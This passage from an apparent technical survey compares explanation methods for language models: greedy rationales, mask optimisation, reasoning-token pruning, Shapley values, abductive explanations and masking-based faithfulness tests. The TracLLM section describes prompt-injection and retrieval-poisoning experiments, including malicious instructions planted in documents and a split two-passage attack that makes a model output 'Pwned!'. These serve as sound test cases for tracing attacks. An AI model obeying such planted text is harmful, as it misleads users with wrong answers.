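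A search that deletes words has a different weakness from one that adds them. Suppose one word is enough by itself, with a probability of 0.55, but two other words together give 0.60. If deleting the first word lowers the probability least, the search deletes it and then cannot remove either of the other two. Adding words would have found the single word at once. Parallel Local Search, which swaps words in and out of several candidate sets, can correct some mistakes of both kinds.

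Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened prompts with delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the part of an input that crashes a program. It cuts the prompt in half and checks whether either half is enough. If not, it tries deleting one piece at a time, and if that fails, it cuts the prompt into smaller pieces. It stops when no single remaining unit can be deleted. This doesn't guarantee the smallest set, since deleting two units together might still work, or a different set might be shorter.

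The prompt was a 1,749-character worked example of how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. A shortened version counted as sufficient if the model gave the same formulas as before for two test inputs, and did so again when rerun. The method uses only the output text, so it would also work with closed models. Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two temperature settings, it removed an average of 65% of the characters, ranging from 38% to 87%.

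The words that remained after shortening were partly specific to each model. When Alfageeh and colleagues gave each shortened prompt to the other five models at temperature zero, 22 of the 30 combinations produced usable output, but only 8 reproduced the original formulas every time. The shortest prompt, about 29 tokens from Llama 3.3 70B, scored below 50% on average with the other models. The prompt from Qwen2.5 32B, about 63 tokens long, worked with none of them. The prompt from Gemma 2 9B, about 90 tokens long, scored 97%.

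Alfageeh and colleagues call what remains the "causal core" of the prompt. The search deleted 43% of the characters in labels such as "P1" and "C1", and 73% of those in notes on how the examples related to each other. But both figures varied widely between runs, and the study covers a single prompt with two test inputs. A shortened prompt had to work only for those two inputs, so some of the deleted text may be necessary for others.

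### Optimising a mask by gradient

Testing words one by one becomes slow when a text has hundreds of them. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, instead adjust all the words at once. Their method, MaRC, gives each word *i* a mask value λᵢ between 0 and 1, and replaces the word's numerical representation with the mixture

λᵢ × word + (1 − λᵢ) × padding token

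A padding token is a meaningless filler that models learn to ignore during training. Because the mixture changes smoothly, the gradient shows how to change every mask value to reduce the loss:

loss = −log *p*(label | kept part) + log *p*(label | hidden part) + length penalty + smoothness penalty

The first term rewards sufficiency and the second rewards comprehensiveness. Because of the second term, MaRC doesn't search for the smallest sufficient set. If a review contains both "superb" and "delightful", either word might be enough to show that it is positive, but the second term favors keeping both so that the hidden part doesn't reveal the label.

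Each word's weight also spreads to its neighbours, so that the mask tends to select phrases rather than scattered words, and the smoothness penalty favours a wider spread. If "dogs" has a weight of 2 and its neighbours have none of their own, a width setting of 1 gives a mask value of 0.88 for "dogs" and 0.68 for the words beside it. A width setting of 4 raises the neighbours' value to 0.83.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews with a BERT classifier. The first two columns of results measure agreement with passages that people marked, and the last two measure faithfulness:

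| Method | Word overlap (F1) | Passage overlap (F1) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Removing one part at a time | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Sampled Shapley | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

MaRC's selections matched people's most closely, but sampled Shapley values scored better on both measures of faithfulness. Brinner and Zarrieß find this unsurprising, because Shapley sampling also adds words in sequence and records the change in the output, much as the two measures do. Their explanation is reasonable, but MaRC's own loss directly rewards sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and MaRC still scored much lower on comprehensiveness. Part of the reason is that the loss also favors smooth passages. Without the smoothness penalty, comprehensiveness rose slightly, to 0.535, and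 passage overlap fell to 0.091.

A single explanation requires hundreds of forward and backward passes, which take two to three minutes for a long review. At that rate, explaining each token of a 100-token response separately would take more than three hours, even with a model as small as BERT. The method also needs gradients, so it can't be used on closed models.

### Choosing reasoning tokens

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this chain becomes part of the context for the answer. Shortening the chain poses the same selection problem. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) start with the full chain and repeatedly delete the token whose removal does the least harm. One version of their method, greedy pruning, measures harm by the log-probability of the answer. The other uses the log-probability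 of the remaining reasoning and the answer together.

The second version gave better training data for other models, but it is harder to interpret as an explanation. Deleting a hard-to-predict token also removes that token's low probability from the total, so the method can delete the token for that reason even if the answer depended on it.

Greedy pruning tests every remaining token before each deletion. Cutting a 250-token chain to 70% of its length takes about 16,000 runs of the model, and processing 8,000 chains took about 20 hours on eight H100 processors. The repeated testing matters because a token's importance changes as others are deleted. Singh and Hakkani-Tür found that rankings computed once from the full chain predicted later deletions less well than rankings recomputed along the way. Any method that scores words once and keeps the top few has this problem.

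On school arithmetic problems, Singh and Hakkani-Tür's method tended to keep numbers and equations and delete pronouns early. Small models trained on the shortened reasoning chains were more accurate than models trained on chains that other methods cut to the same length. Singh and Hakkani-Tür say that their method doesn't guarantee the best subset and that they don't intend the deletion order as a faithful explanation of the model's internal computation.

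Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, avoid the repeated runs by giving each token two scores. Both use the token's internal state, which is the set of numbers that represents it inside the model:

necessity = log *p*(answer | full chain) − log *p*(answer | full chain with the token's state set to zero)

sufficiency = log *p*(answer | the token's state alone) − log *p*(answer | no chain)

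The question is present in every case. Necessity and sufficiency are closely related to the two simplest scores from the first section, which remove a word from the full prefix and add it to an empty one. If we delete whole words in the running example, necessity is 0.60 for "loud", 1.64 for "dogs" and 0.03 for "often", and sufficiency is 1.61, 2.71 and 0 for the same words. Both scores rank the words in the same order.

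The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated (−0.07) on 100 real reasoning chains for mathematics problems. The top 30% of tokens by one score shared 28% of their members with the top 30% by the other, about what two random selections would share. So a token that the full computation relies on often doesn't reveal the answer by itself.

Zhao and colleagues combine the necessity and sufficiency scores, with a weight of 0.6 on necessity. Their method, MIST, estimates both scores from gradients, so a chain of any length needs only two backward passes. They then keep the highest-scoring tokens and train the model on the shortened chains. With Qwen2.5 7B on school arithmetic, the trained model wrote 21.3% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 2.4%. TokenSkip, which uses a separate model to score tokens, cut tokens by 20.0% and accuracy by 4.3%. On harder problems with Llama 3.1 8B, keeping half of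 each chain gave 45.0% accuracy with both scores and 37.5% with sufficiency alone.

These experiments test which tokens make good training material, which is only indirect evidence of which tokens the original model used. Zhao and colleagues also note that their estimates leave out interactions between tokens. If a chain gives the result "120" twice, both copies may get low necessity scores, because zeroing either one changes little, and high sufficiency scores, because each reveals the answer by itself. Neither score shows that one copy would be enough, but greedy pruning can, because it tests the second copy again after deleting the first.

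## What scores and selected words each reveal

The two copies of "120" are redundant, but in other inputs, two words matter only together. To compare how scores and rationales represent these situations, suppose a model gives its output a probability of 0.9 when the input contains both of two cues and 0 when it contains neither. Either cue alone gives 0.9 in case A and 0 in case B.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for tracing an answer back to passages in a long prompt, gives examples of both cases. In one, the question is when a television series returns. One passage states the date, and another contains a planted instruction to output that date. Either passage is enough to produce the answer, as in case A. In the other, the question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, and another that Bob is taller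 than Charlie. The model needs both passages to work out the answer, as in case B.

| | Case A: either is enough | Case B: both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding each cue to an empty input | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0 |
| Removing each cue from the full input | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Shapley values | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Smallest rationale | one cue | both cues |
| Interaction | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| SyntaxShap, first cue as root | 0.9, 0.45 | 0, 0.45 |

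The Shapley values are the same in both cases because they average the first two rows. If each cue alone gives a probability of *s*, it adds *s* when it comes first and 0.9 − *s* when it comes second. The average is 0.45 whatever *s* is. Deleting one cue lowers the probability by 0 in case A and by 0.9 in case B, so 0.45 is not the effect of deletion in either case.

The smallest rationale distinguishes case A from case B, but in case A it includes one cue and omits the other. It also doesn't distinguish case B from a third case, where each cue alone gives 0.45 and the effects add up. If the prediction needs a probability above 0.5, the rationale contains both cues in either case. The interaction between the cues is 0 when their effects add up, so it separates all three cases. But there is one interaction for each pair of words, so a twenty-word prompt has 190.

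SyntaxShap distinguishes the cases only because it tends to score a redundant root too high and a root that works in combination with other words too low. In case B the root scores 0, although the output requires it. Someone who kept only the top-scoring word would discard a necessary one.

Comprehensiveness can show that a rationale leaves out a cue. In case A, removing the one-word rationale leaves the probability at 0.9, so the rationale's comprehensiveness is 0 and something else in the input must also support the output. In case B, the two-word rationale has a comprehensiveness of 0.9.

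### Abductive explanations

The most direct attack on Shapley values as explanations comes from researchers who define explanations as sets. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped. If *f* is the model and *a* is the actual input, a set *S* guarantees the prediction when, for every possible input *x*,

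if *xᵢ* = *aᵢ* for every *i* in *S*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*a*)

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant if it belongs to none. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that an irrelevant feature should score zero and a relevant one should not. They use a function of three binary features to show that Shapley values can violate both conditions. The function outputs *x*₂ when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₃ when *x*₁ is 0.

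For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Fixing *x*₁ at 1 and *x*₂ at 0 guarantees that output, and neither is enough alone. The only abductive explanation is {*x*₁, *x*₂}, so *x*₃ is irrelevant. To compute Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva define *v*(*S*) as the average output when the features in *S* keep their actual values and the others take every combination of 0 and 1 equally often:

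| Features kept | *v* for input (1, 0, 1) | *v* for input (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *x*₁ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *x*₂ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| *x*₃ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| *x*₁, *x*₂ | 0 | 1 |
| *x*₁, *x*₃ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *x*₂, *x*₃ | 0.50 | 1 |
| all | 0 | 1 |

In the first column of values, adding *x*₃ raises *v* by 0.25 if no feature is present or if only *x*₂ is, but has no effect once *x*₁ is present. The Shapley value of *x*₃ is therefore 0.25/3 + 0.25/6 = 0.125, although the feature is irrelevant.

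The input (1, 1, 1) shows the opposite problem. It has two abductive explanations, {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₂, *x*₃}, so all three features are relevant. But adding *x*₁ to {*x*₂} raises *v* by 0.25, adding it to {*x*₃} lowers *v* by 0.25, and adding it to any other set has no effect. The two changes have equal weight and cancel, so *x*₁ scores zero.

A prompt can work like this function. Suppose it contains two documents and an instruction to answer from the first. The second document has no effect while the instruction is present, but it may affect the answer when the instruction is hidden. The second document's Shapley value averages its effect over both situations.

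*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) checked every function of four such features, except the two that always give the same output. In 99.7% of the 65,534 functions, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero score for at least one input. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs and is counted if the problem occurs for any of them, so the problem is less common for a single prediction than these percentages suggest. Across all functions, irrelevant features outranked relevant ones for at most 10% of inputs and ranked first for at most 0.2%.

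Randomly chosen functions may also differ from trained models, so *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examined two published decision trees. It found an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one for 19.7% of inputs in one tree and 16.8% in the other. One tree diagnoses a disease from symptoms. For one patient, age and either home area or vomiting were enough to determine the diagnosis. The absence of petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, was irrelevant but scored −0.143, while home area and vomiting scored only 0.045 each.

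Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that such functions exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. NeurIPS rejected that paper, and *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

### Is a nonzero score for an irrelevant feature a mistake?

The examples don't violate the Shapley axioms, because nullity guarantees a zero only for a feature that never changes *v*, and *x*₃ does change it. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that early advocates of the method promised a contribution of zero for any feature with "no influence on the prediction". The disagreement is about what "influence" means. A Shapley value measures how a feature moves the average output as other features become known, while relevance concerns which features can guarantee the output.

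We get the same disagreement on "Loud dogs often" if we replace the guarantee with the masking test for rationales. The only minimal set that predicts "bark" is {loud, dogs}, so "often" is irrelevant under this test, yet its Shapley value is 0.017. The score correctly reflects that "often" raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.62, but it doesn't show that the model needed "often" to predict "bark".

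The ranking problem is more serious because people often use the highest scores to identify which features determined a prediction. The decision trees show that this can identify the wrong features even when the scores are exact.

Another objection is that relevance depends on a debatable definition of explanation. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* replies that a feature in no minimal sufficient set is also in no sufficient set of the smallest size, so requiring the shortest explanations would not make it relevant. This addresses objections about how to choose among sufficient sets, but not the objection that an explanation need not guarantee the prediction.

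For text, the guarantee is also very strict. {loud, dogs} is an abductive explanation for "bark" only if the model predicts "bark" whatever the third word is, including "and" or "never". In a long prompt, almost any word could be replaced by one that changes the answer, so the only abductive explanation might be the whole prompt, which would make every word relevant. Vafa and colleagues avoid this by leaving the other words out when they search for rationales, instead of trying every replacement, but their rationales provide no such guarantee.

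### Changing the value function

The critics later blamed the choice of value function rather than the Shapley formula itself in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). They propose setting *v*(*S*) to 1 if the features in *S* guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts the same function and links it to measures of voting power, which credit a voter for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

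With this change, the scores for the input (1, 0, 1) are 0.5 for *x*₁, 0.5 for *x*₂ and 0 for *x*₃. For (1, 1, 1), they are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature now scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

This solves the intended problem, but it does not distinguish between the two-cue cases. If a probability of 0.9 counts as making the prediction, each cue scores 0.5 in both A and B. The new function also discards differences in probability. If the masking test again replaces the guarantee, "loud" and "dogs" in "Loud dogs often" would each score 0.5 and "often" would score 0, although "dogs" raises the probability of "bark" much more than "loud" does.

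A milder change sets *v*(*S*) to the share of inputs that keep the prediction the same when the features in *S* are fixed. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on six small decision trees with more than two output classes. The standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 4 to 15 of each tree's 16 or 24 inputs, while the modified version never did. But for a model whose only outputs are 0 and 1, the change can only reverse the signs of the scores, so it doesn't help with the switch function.

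Scores that are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant can be much harder to compute than standard Shapley values. For some families of classifiers, fast algorithms exist for the standard values, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Checking whether a feature's stricter score is zero would decide its relevance, so no fast algorithm can compute these scores for those families unless P = NP.

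*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a practical version called nuSHAP. It estimates the scores by sampling random orders. For complex models, it checks whether a set is sufficient on only a sample of inputs. This makes it about as fast as SHAP, but the guarantee then covers only the sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from the two tools on eleven datasets. Average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset on irises. They see "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too strong a description of the iris result. We should also expect low overlap from two different value functions, and it doesn't show which ranking is more useful. None of these experiments used a language model.

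### Turning scores into a set

A rationale made up of only the top-scoring words omits their scores, so "dogs" at 0.397 and "loud" at 0.187 look equally important. It also omits words that counted against the output. In Chen and Guo's example, a rationale containing only "AI" would not show that "lending" counted against the technology sector, and would make the classifier look more certain than it was.

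The set can also be a poor choice even when every score is exact. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen warned in 2021 that the Shapley axioms can work against the goals of feature selection, and Amara and colleagues cite this warning in defence of SyntaxShap. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that "superb" or "wonderful" raises the probability of a positive label by 0.60, that having both adds nothing more, and that "recommend" always adds 0.25:

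| Words kept | Probability |
|---|---|
| superb, wonderful | 0.60 |
| superb, recommend | 0.85 |
| wonderful, recommend | 0.85 |
| all three | 0.85 |

The symmetry and efficiency axioms make "superb" and "wonderful" split the 0.60 equally, so each scores 0.30, while "recommend" scores 0.25. Selecting the two highest-scoring words therefore gives the redundant pair, which is the worst possible choice of two.

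More repetition causes the opposite error. If the review also contained "excellent", with the same effect as the other two words of praise, the three would each score 0.20. "Recommend" would then rank first, although by itself it gives a probability of only 0.25, while any one of the words of praise alone gives 0.60.

Keeping a fixed number of words also causes problems. One word is enough in case A but gives a probability of 0 in case B, while two words are enough in B but include an unnecessary one in A. Adding words in order of score until the model makes the original prediction gives the right number in both cases, but this rule can still keep unnecessary words if the scores rank the words badly. For example, if the positive label needed a probability of 0.7, the rule would keep all three words of the first review, though two would be enough.

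### Choosing one rationale among several

When two words of praise are redundant, a search for a rationale can return just one of them along with "recommend". The result is a valid explanation, but someone who reads it as a list of everything that mattered would wrongly conclude that the other word of praise had no effect. Which of the two appears may depend only on how the program breaks ties.

The number of valid rationales can grow quickly when words are redundant. If a prediction needs one word from each of five redundant pairs, there are 2⁵ = 32 smallest rationales, and removing two words changes the prediction only if they belong to the same pair.

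Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature necessary if it appears in every rationale and relevant if it appears in at least one. A method could report which words are necessary and which are relevant instead of listing every rationale. In case A, both cues are relevant but neither is necessary, while in case B both are necessary. For the switch function with input (1, 1, 1), only *x*₂ is necessary.

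Another option is to report contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can change the prediction if they are allowed to vary. Each contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every abductive explanation. Using removal instead of replacement in the two-cue cases, the answers swap:

| | Enough to keep the prediction | Enough to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | either cue | both cues |
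| Case B | both cues | either cue |

Someone checking whether an answer has support may need only one sufficient passage, but a developer who wants to stop a model from repeating a false claim needs the contrastive set. In case A, for example, the model will repeat the claim until both sources are removed.

Huang and Marques-Silva suggest scoring features by how often they occur in abductive explanations, with more weight on shorter explanations. Irrelevant features would score zero, but the method has to list all the explanations, and their number can grow exponentially.

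### How many times the model has to run

Finding one sufficient set can take far less computation than estimating Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that finding an abductive explanation requires checking only about as many sets as there are features. The simplest procedure goes through the features once and drops each one that is not needed. For a general model, checking whether a set guarantees the output can be hard, but with masking each check takes a single run of the model.

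The table counts runs for a single output token, including the run on the full input. The searches stop at a rationale of three words:

| Method | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by removing one word at a time | 21 | 201 |
| One pass of deletions | 21 | 201 |
| Greedy search, adding words | 58 | 598 |
| Sampled Shapley, 100 random orders | 1,902 | 19,902 |
| Exhaustive search for the smallest set | up to 1,351 | up to 1,333,501 |
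| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

The single deletion pass takes the least computation, but its result depends on the order in which it tries the words. With masked text, it may also leave a word that a second pass could delete, because removing one word can make another unnecessary.

Long responses reduce the advantage of searching. When a program has access to probabilities, one run on a shortened prompt gives the probability of every token in an existing response. The same 19,902 runs can therefore provide Shapley values for all 100 tokens of a response to a 200-word prompt. Greedy searches can share their first step, but may then have to continue separately for each token. Finding three-word rationales for all 100 tokens could take almost 40,000 runs. These runs include at most three words of the prompt, so the total computation could still be lower.

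Sampling also reduces accuracy. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the rankings from the SHAP software with exact Shapley values for 3,200 inputs to small classifiers. SHAP ordered every pair of features correctly for only 3.5% of the inputs. An incorrect order matters most when someone selects a set of features by keeping only the top of the ranking.

### TracLLM: searching with scores

TracLLM combines a search with attribution scores. It looks for the *K* passages in a long prompt that contributed most to an output, where the user chooses *K*. The method has four steps:

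1. Split the prompt into halves, quarters and so on until there are more than *K* groups of passages.
2. Score each group, for example by its estimated Shapley value.
3. Keep the *K* groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split the remaining groups in half and return to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

With 200 passages and *K* = 5, the search scores eight groups of 25 in the first round and at most ten groups in each later round. This takes up to about 58 model runs for each random order, compared with about 200 for ordinary Shapley sampling. Later runs leave out the discarded passages, so the model also processes about a ninth as much text.

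Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds all the responsible passages if any one of them is enough to produce the output, or if the output requires all of them. These are general versions of cases A and B. The proof assumes that *v* is 1 when the model gives the same output and 0 otherwise, and that *K* is at least the number of responsible passages. Groups containing a responsible passage then have positive Shapley values and all others score zero, so the search never discards a responsible passage.

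Combining the two situations can break this guarantee. Suppose an output needs an instruction and either of two copies of a fact. If the instruction and one copy are in the same group, that group alone is enough to produce the output. The group with the other copy adds nothing, whatever order the groups are added in, so it scores zero and may be discarded.

TracLLM scores a passage by averaging only the passage's largest contributions, for instance the top 20%, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning adds nothing until the other passages are present. It can also combine several scoring methods by taking the highest score that any of them gives a passage.

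Both changes help avoid missing a responsible passage, but they make the scores less informative. In the two-cue cases, each cue adds 0.9 in half the orders and 0 in the other half. Averaging the top 20% therefore gives each cue 0.9 in both cases, and the scores sum to twice the total effect. Taking the larger of a cue's score alone and its score by removal also gives 0.9 in both cases, although the two scores separately would distinguish A from B.

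Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on Llama 3.1 8B after planting text that caused wrong answers. In one test, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into long documents from MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset. In another, they added five false passages per question to the collection from which a search system retrieved passages for questions from Natural Questions. Precision is the share of the reported passages that contained planted text:

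| Method | MuSiQue: precision | MuSiQue: seconds | Natural Questions: precision | Natural Questions: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Sampled Shapley | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| Removing one passage | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |

TracLLM clearly beat sampled Shapley, which Wang and colleagues limited to five or ten random orders to keep the running times similar. But giving the model one passage at a time did almost as well as TracLLM and was 80 to 96 times faster.

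This is because each planted text could usually produce the wrong answer by itself, as in case A of the two-cue cases. Testing each passage by itself therefore works well, and removing one passage fails because the other planted texts remain. Wang and colleagues also describe an attack that resembles case B, in which one passage states that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!" and another tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Testing passages one at a time would probably miss this attack, so the attack would be a better test of TracLLM's more elaborate search.

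The methods in this comparison all rank passages, and none searches for the smallest sufficient set. Vafa and colleagues tested greedy rationales but did not compare them with Shapley values. Brinner and Zarrieß did compare their masks with Shapley values, but only on a classifier.

The practical importance of the choice between scores and rationales depends on how often real prompts resemble case A or case B. Singhvi and colleagues measured the size of each interaction but not its sign, so their results can't show how often each case occurs.

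## Testing faithfulness by removing words

No one has a record of which words a language model relied on, so researchers usually test an explanation by hiding either the words it selects or all the other words, and measuring how much the output changes.

Scores are easy to test in this way because they rank the words. The tester removes words from the top of the ranking and averages the drop in probability over several cut-offs, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. "Loud dogs often" is short enough to test at every cut-off, from removing nothing to removing all three words. Shapley values rank "dogs" first, "loud" second and "often" third. Removing words in that order gives "bark" probabilities of 0.62, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.02, for an average comprehensiveness of 0.425. Keeping words in the same order gives 0.02, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.62, for an average sufficiency of 0.235. If "loud" came first,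 the averages would be 0.37 and 0.285, so the Shapley ranking does better on both measures.

### Why sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree

The two measures don't always agree. In the earlier film review, either "superb" or "wonderful" gives the positive label a probability of 0.60, "recommend" alone gives 0.25, and all three give 0.85. If an explanation can contain only one word, the measures prefer different words:

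| Word chosen | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.25 | 0 |
| recommend | 0.60 | 0.25 |

"Superb" alone supports the label best, but removing it changes nothing while "wonderful" remains. A method that finds strong words will do well on sufficiency, and one that finds irreplaceable words on comprehensiveness. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the difference between "nearly sufficient" and "necessary" evidence.

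Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that the model's confidence also limits both measures. If a model gives its prediction a probability of 0.95, comprehensiveness can reach 0.95, but sufficiency can't go below −0.05. At a probability of 0.55, the limits are 0.55 and −0.45. This makes average scores hard to compare between models.

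Recent tests on language models show the same disagreement. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the correct next token in Llama 3.1 8B after removing the top-ranked tokens and after keeping only those tokens. On film reviews, attention rollout, which traces attention through all the layers, scored 92.5 out of 100 when only its top tokens were kept, compared with 85.9 for a random ranking. When those tokens were removed, a lower score was better, and rollout did slightly worse than the random ranking, with 85.3 compared with 84.4.

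### Searching for the best test score

A greedy rationale is not complete until the model makes its original prediction from the chosen words, so testing whether those words are sufficient only confirms that the search worked. Comparing the probabilities of that prediction is more informative, but it still favours a search designed to maximise the probability over a method designed for a different purpose.

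Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, took this to its conclusion by searching directly for the word ranking with the best test score. They used the difference between average comprehensiveness and average sufficiency as the target. Their beam search builds a ranking from the top, one word at a time, and keeps the best 100 partial rankings at each step. They tested it on a RoBERTa model that classifies the sentiment of film-review sentences:

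| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Share of words removed before the prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% |

Beam search scored best on both parts of the objective it optimizes. Even when it kept only one partial ranking at each step, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717 and took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME.

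The search did not optimise the measure in the table's last column, but that measure also removes words in order of rank, so it is closely related to comprehensiveness. A different method would score best on a different measure. For example, removing one word at a time is by definition the best way to find the single word whose removal lowers the probability most. Zhou and Shah prove that this method is optimal for two of the six measures they studied.

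They argue that anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the definition of a good explanation should search for the explanation with the best score. Without that definition, scoring better than other methods on these measures is little evidence that the search found what the model used.

### Masked inputs and accidents of training

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question whether masking tests measure what people think they measure. They argue that when a particular trained model loses confidence on a masked text, hiding the words did cause the drop. A model trained with masked texts as normal inputs would be a different model. They therefore find too weak the earlier criticism that we can't tell whether the drop comes from lost information or from the strangeness of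 the input.

Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to show how a model learned to treat words as evidence. But if the training data contained no masked texts, the model did not learn from it how to respond to them. Its response then depends heavily on factors such as the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's settings. Hase and colleagues call explanations based on these responses "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

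Their clearest example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction by masking, we would have to replace the only word with a mask token, so every explanation would depend on the model's output for an input that never appeared in training.

The problem affects both the explanation and the test. Suppose we train two copies of the model in the running example from different starting weights. Both give "bark" a probability of 0.62 after the full prefix, but given only "dogs", the first gives it 0.30 and the second 0.50. The sufficiency of {dogs} is then 0.32 in the first copy and 0.12 in the second, and the Shapley values of "dogs" are 0.397 and 0.463. If neither copy saw prefixes with missing words during training, these differences may be accidents of the starting weights.

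Hsia and colleagues showed that faithfulness scores can easily change while a model's behaviour on ordinary text stays the same. They wrapped text classifiers in a program that detects whether an input is a complete text, only the explanation, or the text without the explanation. The program passes complete texts to the original classifier. For the predicted label, it returns a confidence of 1 when given only the explanation and 0 when given the text without it.

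On film reviews, the wrapper left the classifier's accuracy unchanged but raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 and of random explanations from 0.01 to 0.65. Without the wrapper, LIME scored only 0.38. Such a wrapper has to be added deliberately, but the UNIREX results suggest that training for high comprehensiveness can have a milder form of the same effect. Hsia and colleagues also found that a simple method of encoding the label in the selected words can achieve the best possible score on EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to detect such encoding.

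### Five ways to hide a word

Some forms of masking may give a model less unusual input than others. Hase and colleagues compared five methods: deleting a word, replacing it with a mask token, hiding it from attention, replacing its numerical representation with zeros, and averaging the results over replacement words that a language model suggests.

Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two classification datasets, then used five masking methods to hide a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words. Because all five methods hid the same proportion of words at random, the researchers attribute differences in accuracy to the form of masking.

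Of the ways to remove words, hiding them from attention and replacing them with a mask token reduced accuracy the least. For RoBERTa on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the better of these two was up to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than the best of the other methods. For BERT on film-review sentences, replacing words with zeros was up to 10.5 points less accurate than using the mask token. Jantsch and colleagues still used zeros in their 2026 tests.

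Averaging over suggested words was often more than 10 points behind the best method in accuracy and took over ten times as long. Covert and colleagues lean towards this kind of averaging on theoretical grounds, so the result is surprising. But accuracy may not be a fair test, because a suggested word can add evidence of its own, as when a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "terrible" instead of "superb".

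### Training on masked texts

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose including masked texts in training, as Vafa and colleagues independently did when they fine-tuned GPT-2. For every training text, Hase and colleagues add a copy with the same label in which only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words remain, chosen at random. This improved accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the forms of masking they tested. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

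Hase and colleagues argue that the masked copy can keep the original label even when the words that justified it are missing, because a good model will learn to make less confident predictions when the input contains less evidence. A harder problem is that explanation methods don't choose words at random. Training on the masks these methods produce could take up to 1,000 times as many model runs, and a limited attempt gave mixed results.

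Training on masked texts often worsened the faithfulness scores. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best comprehensiveness found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 percentage points. Hase and colleagues think that when masked texts are unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find words whose removal sends its confidence to an extreme. They warn that appearing easier to explain is not a good reason to choose a normally trained model.

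Large language models can be pretrained with masking. Steerling-8B, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, learned from 1.2 trillion tokens by filling in masked tokens. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its training makes it more suitable for masking tests, but this doesn't help people who need to explain a model they already use.

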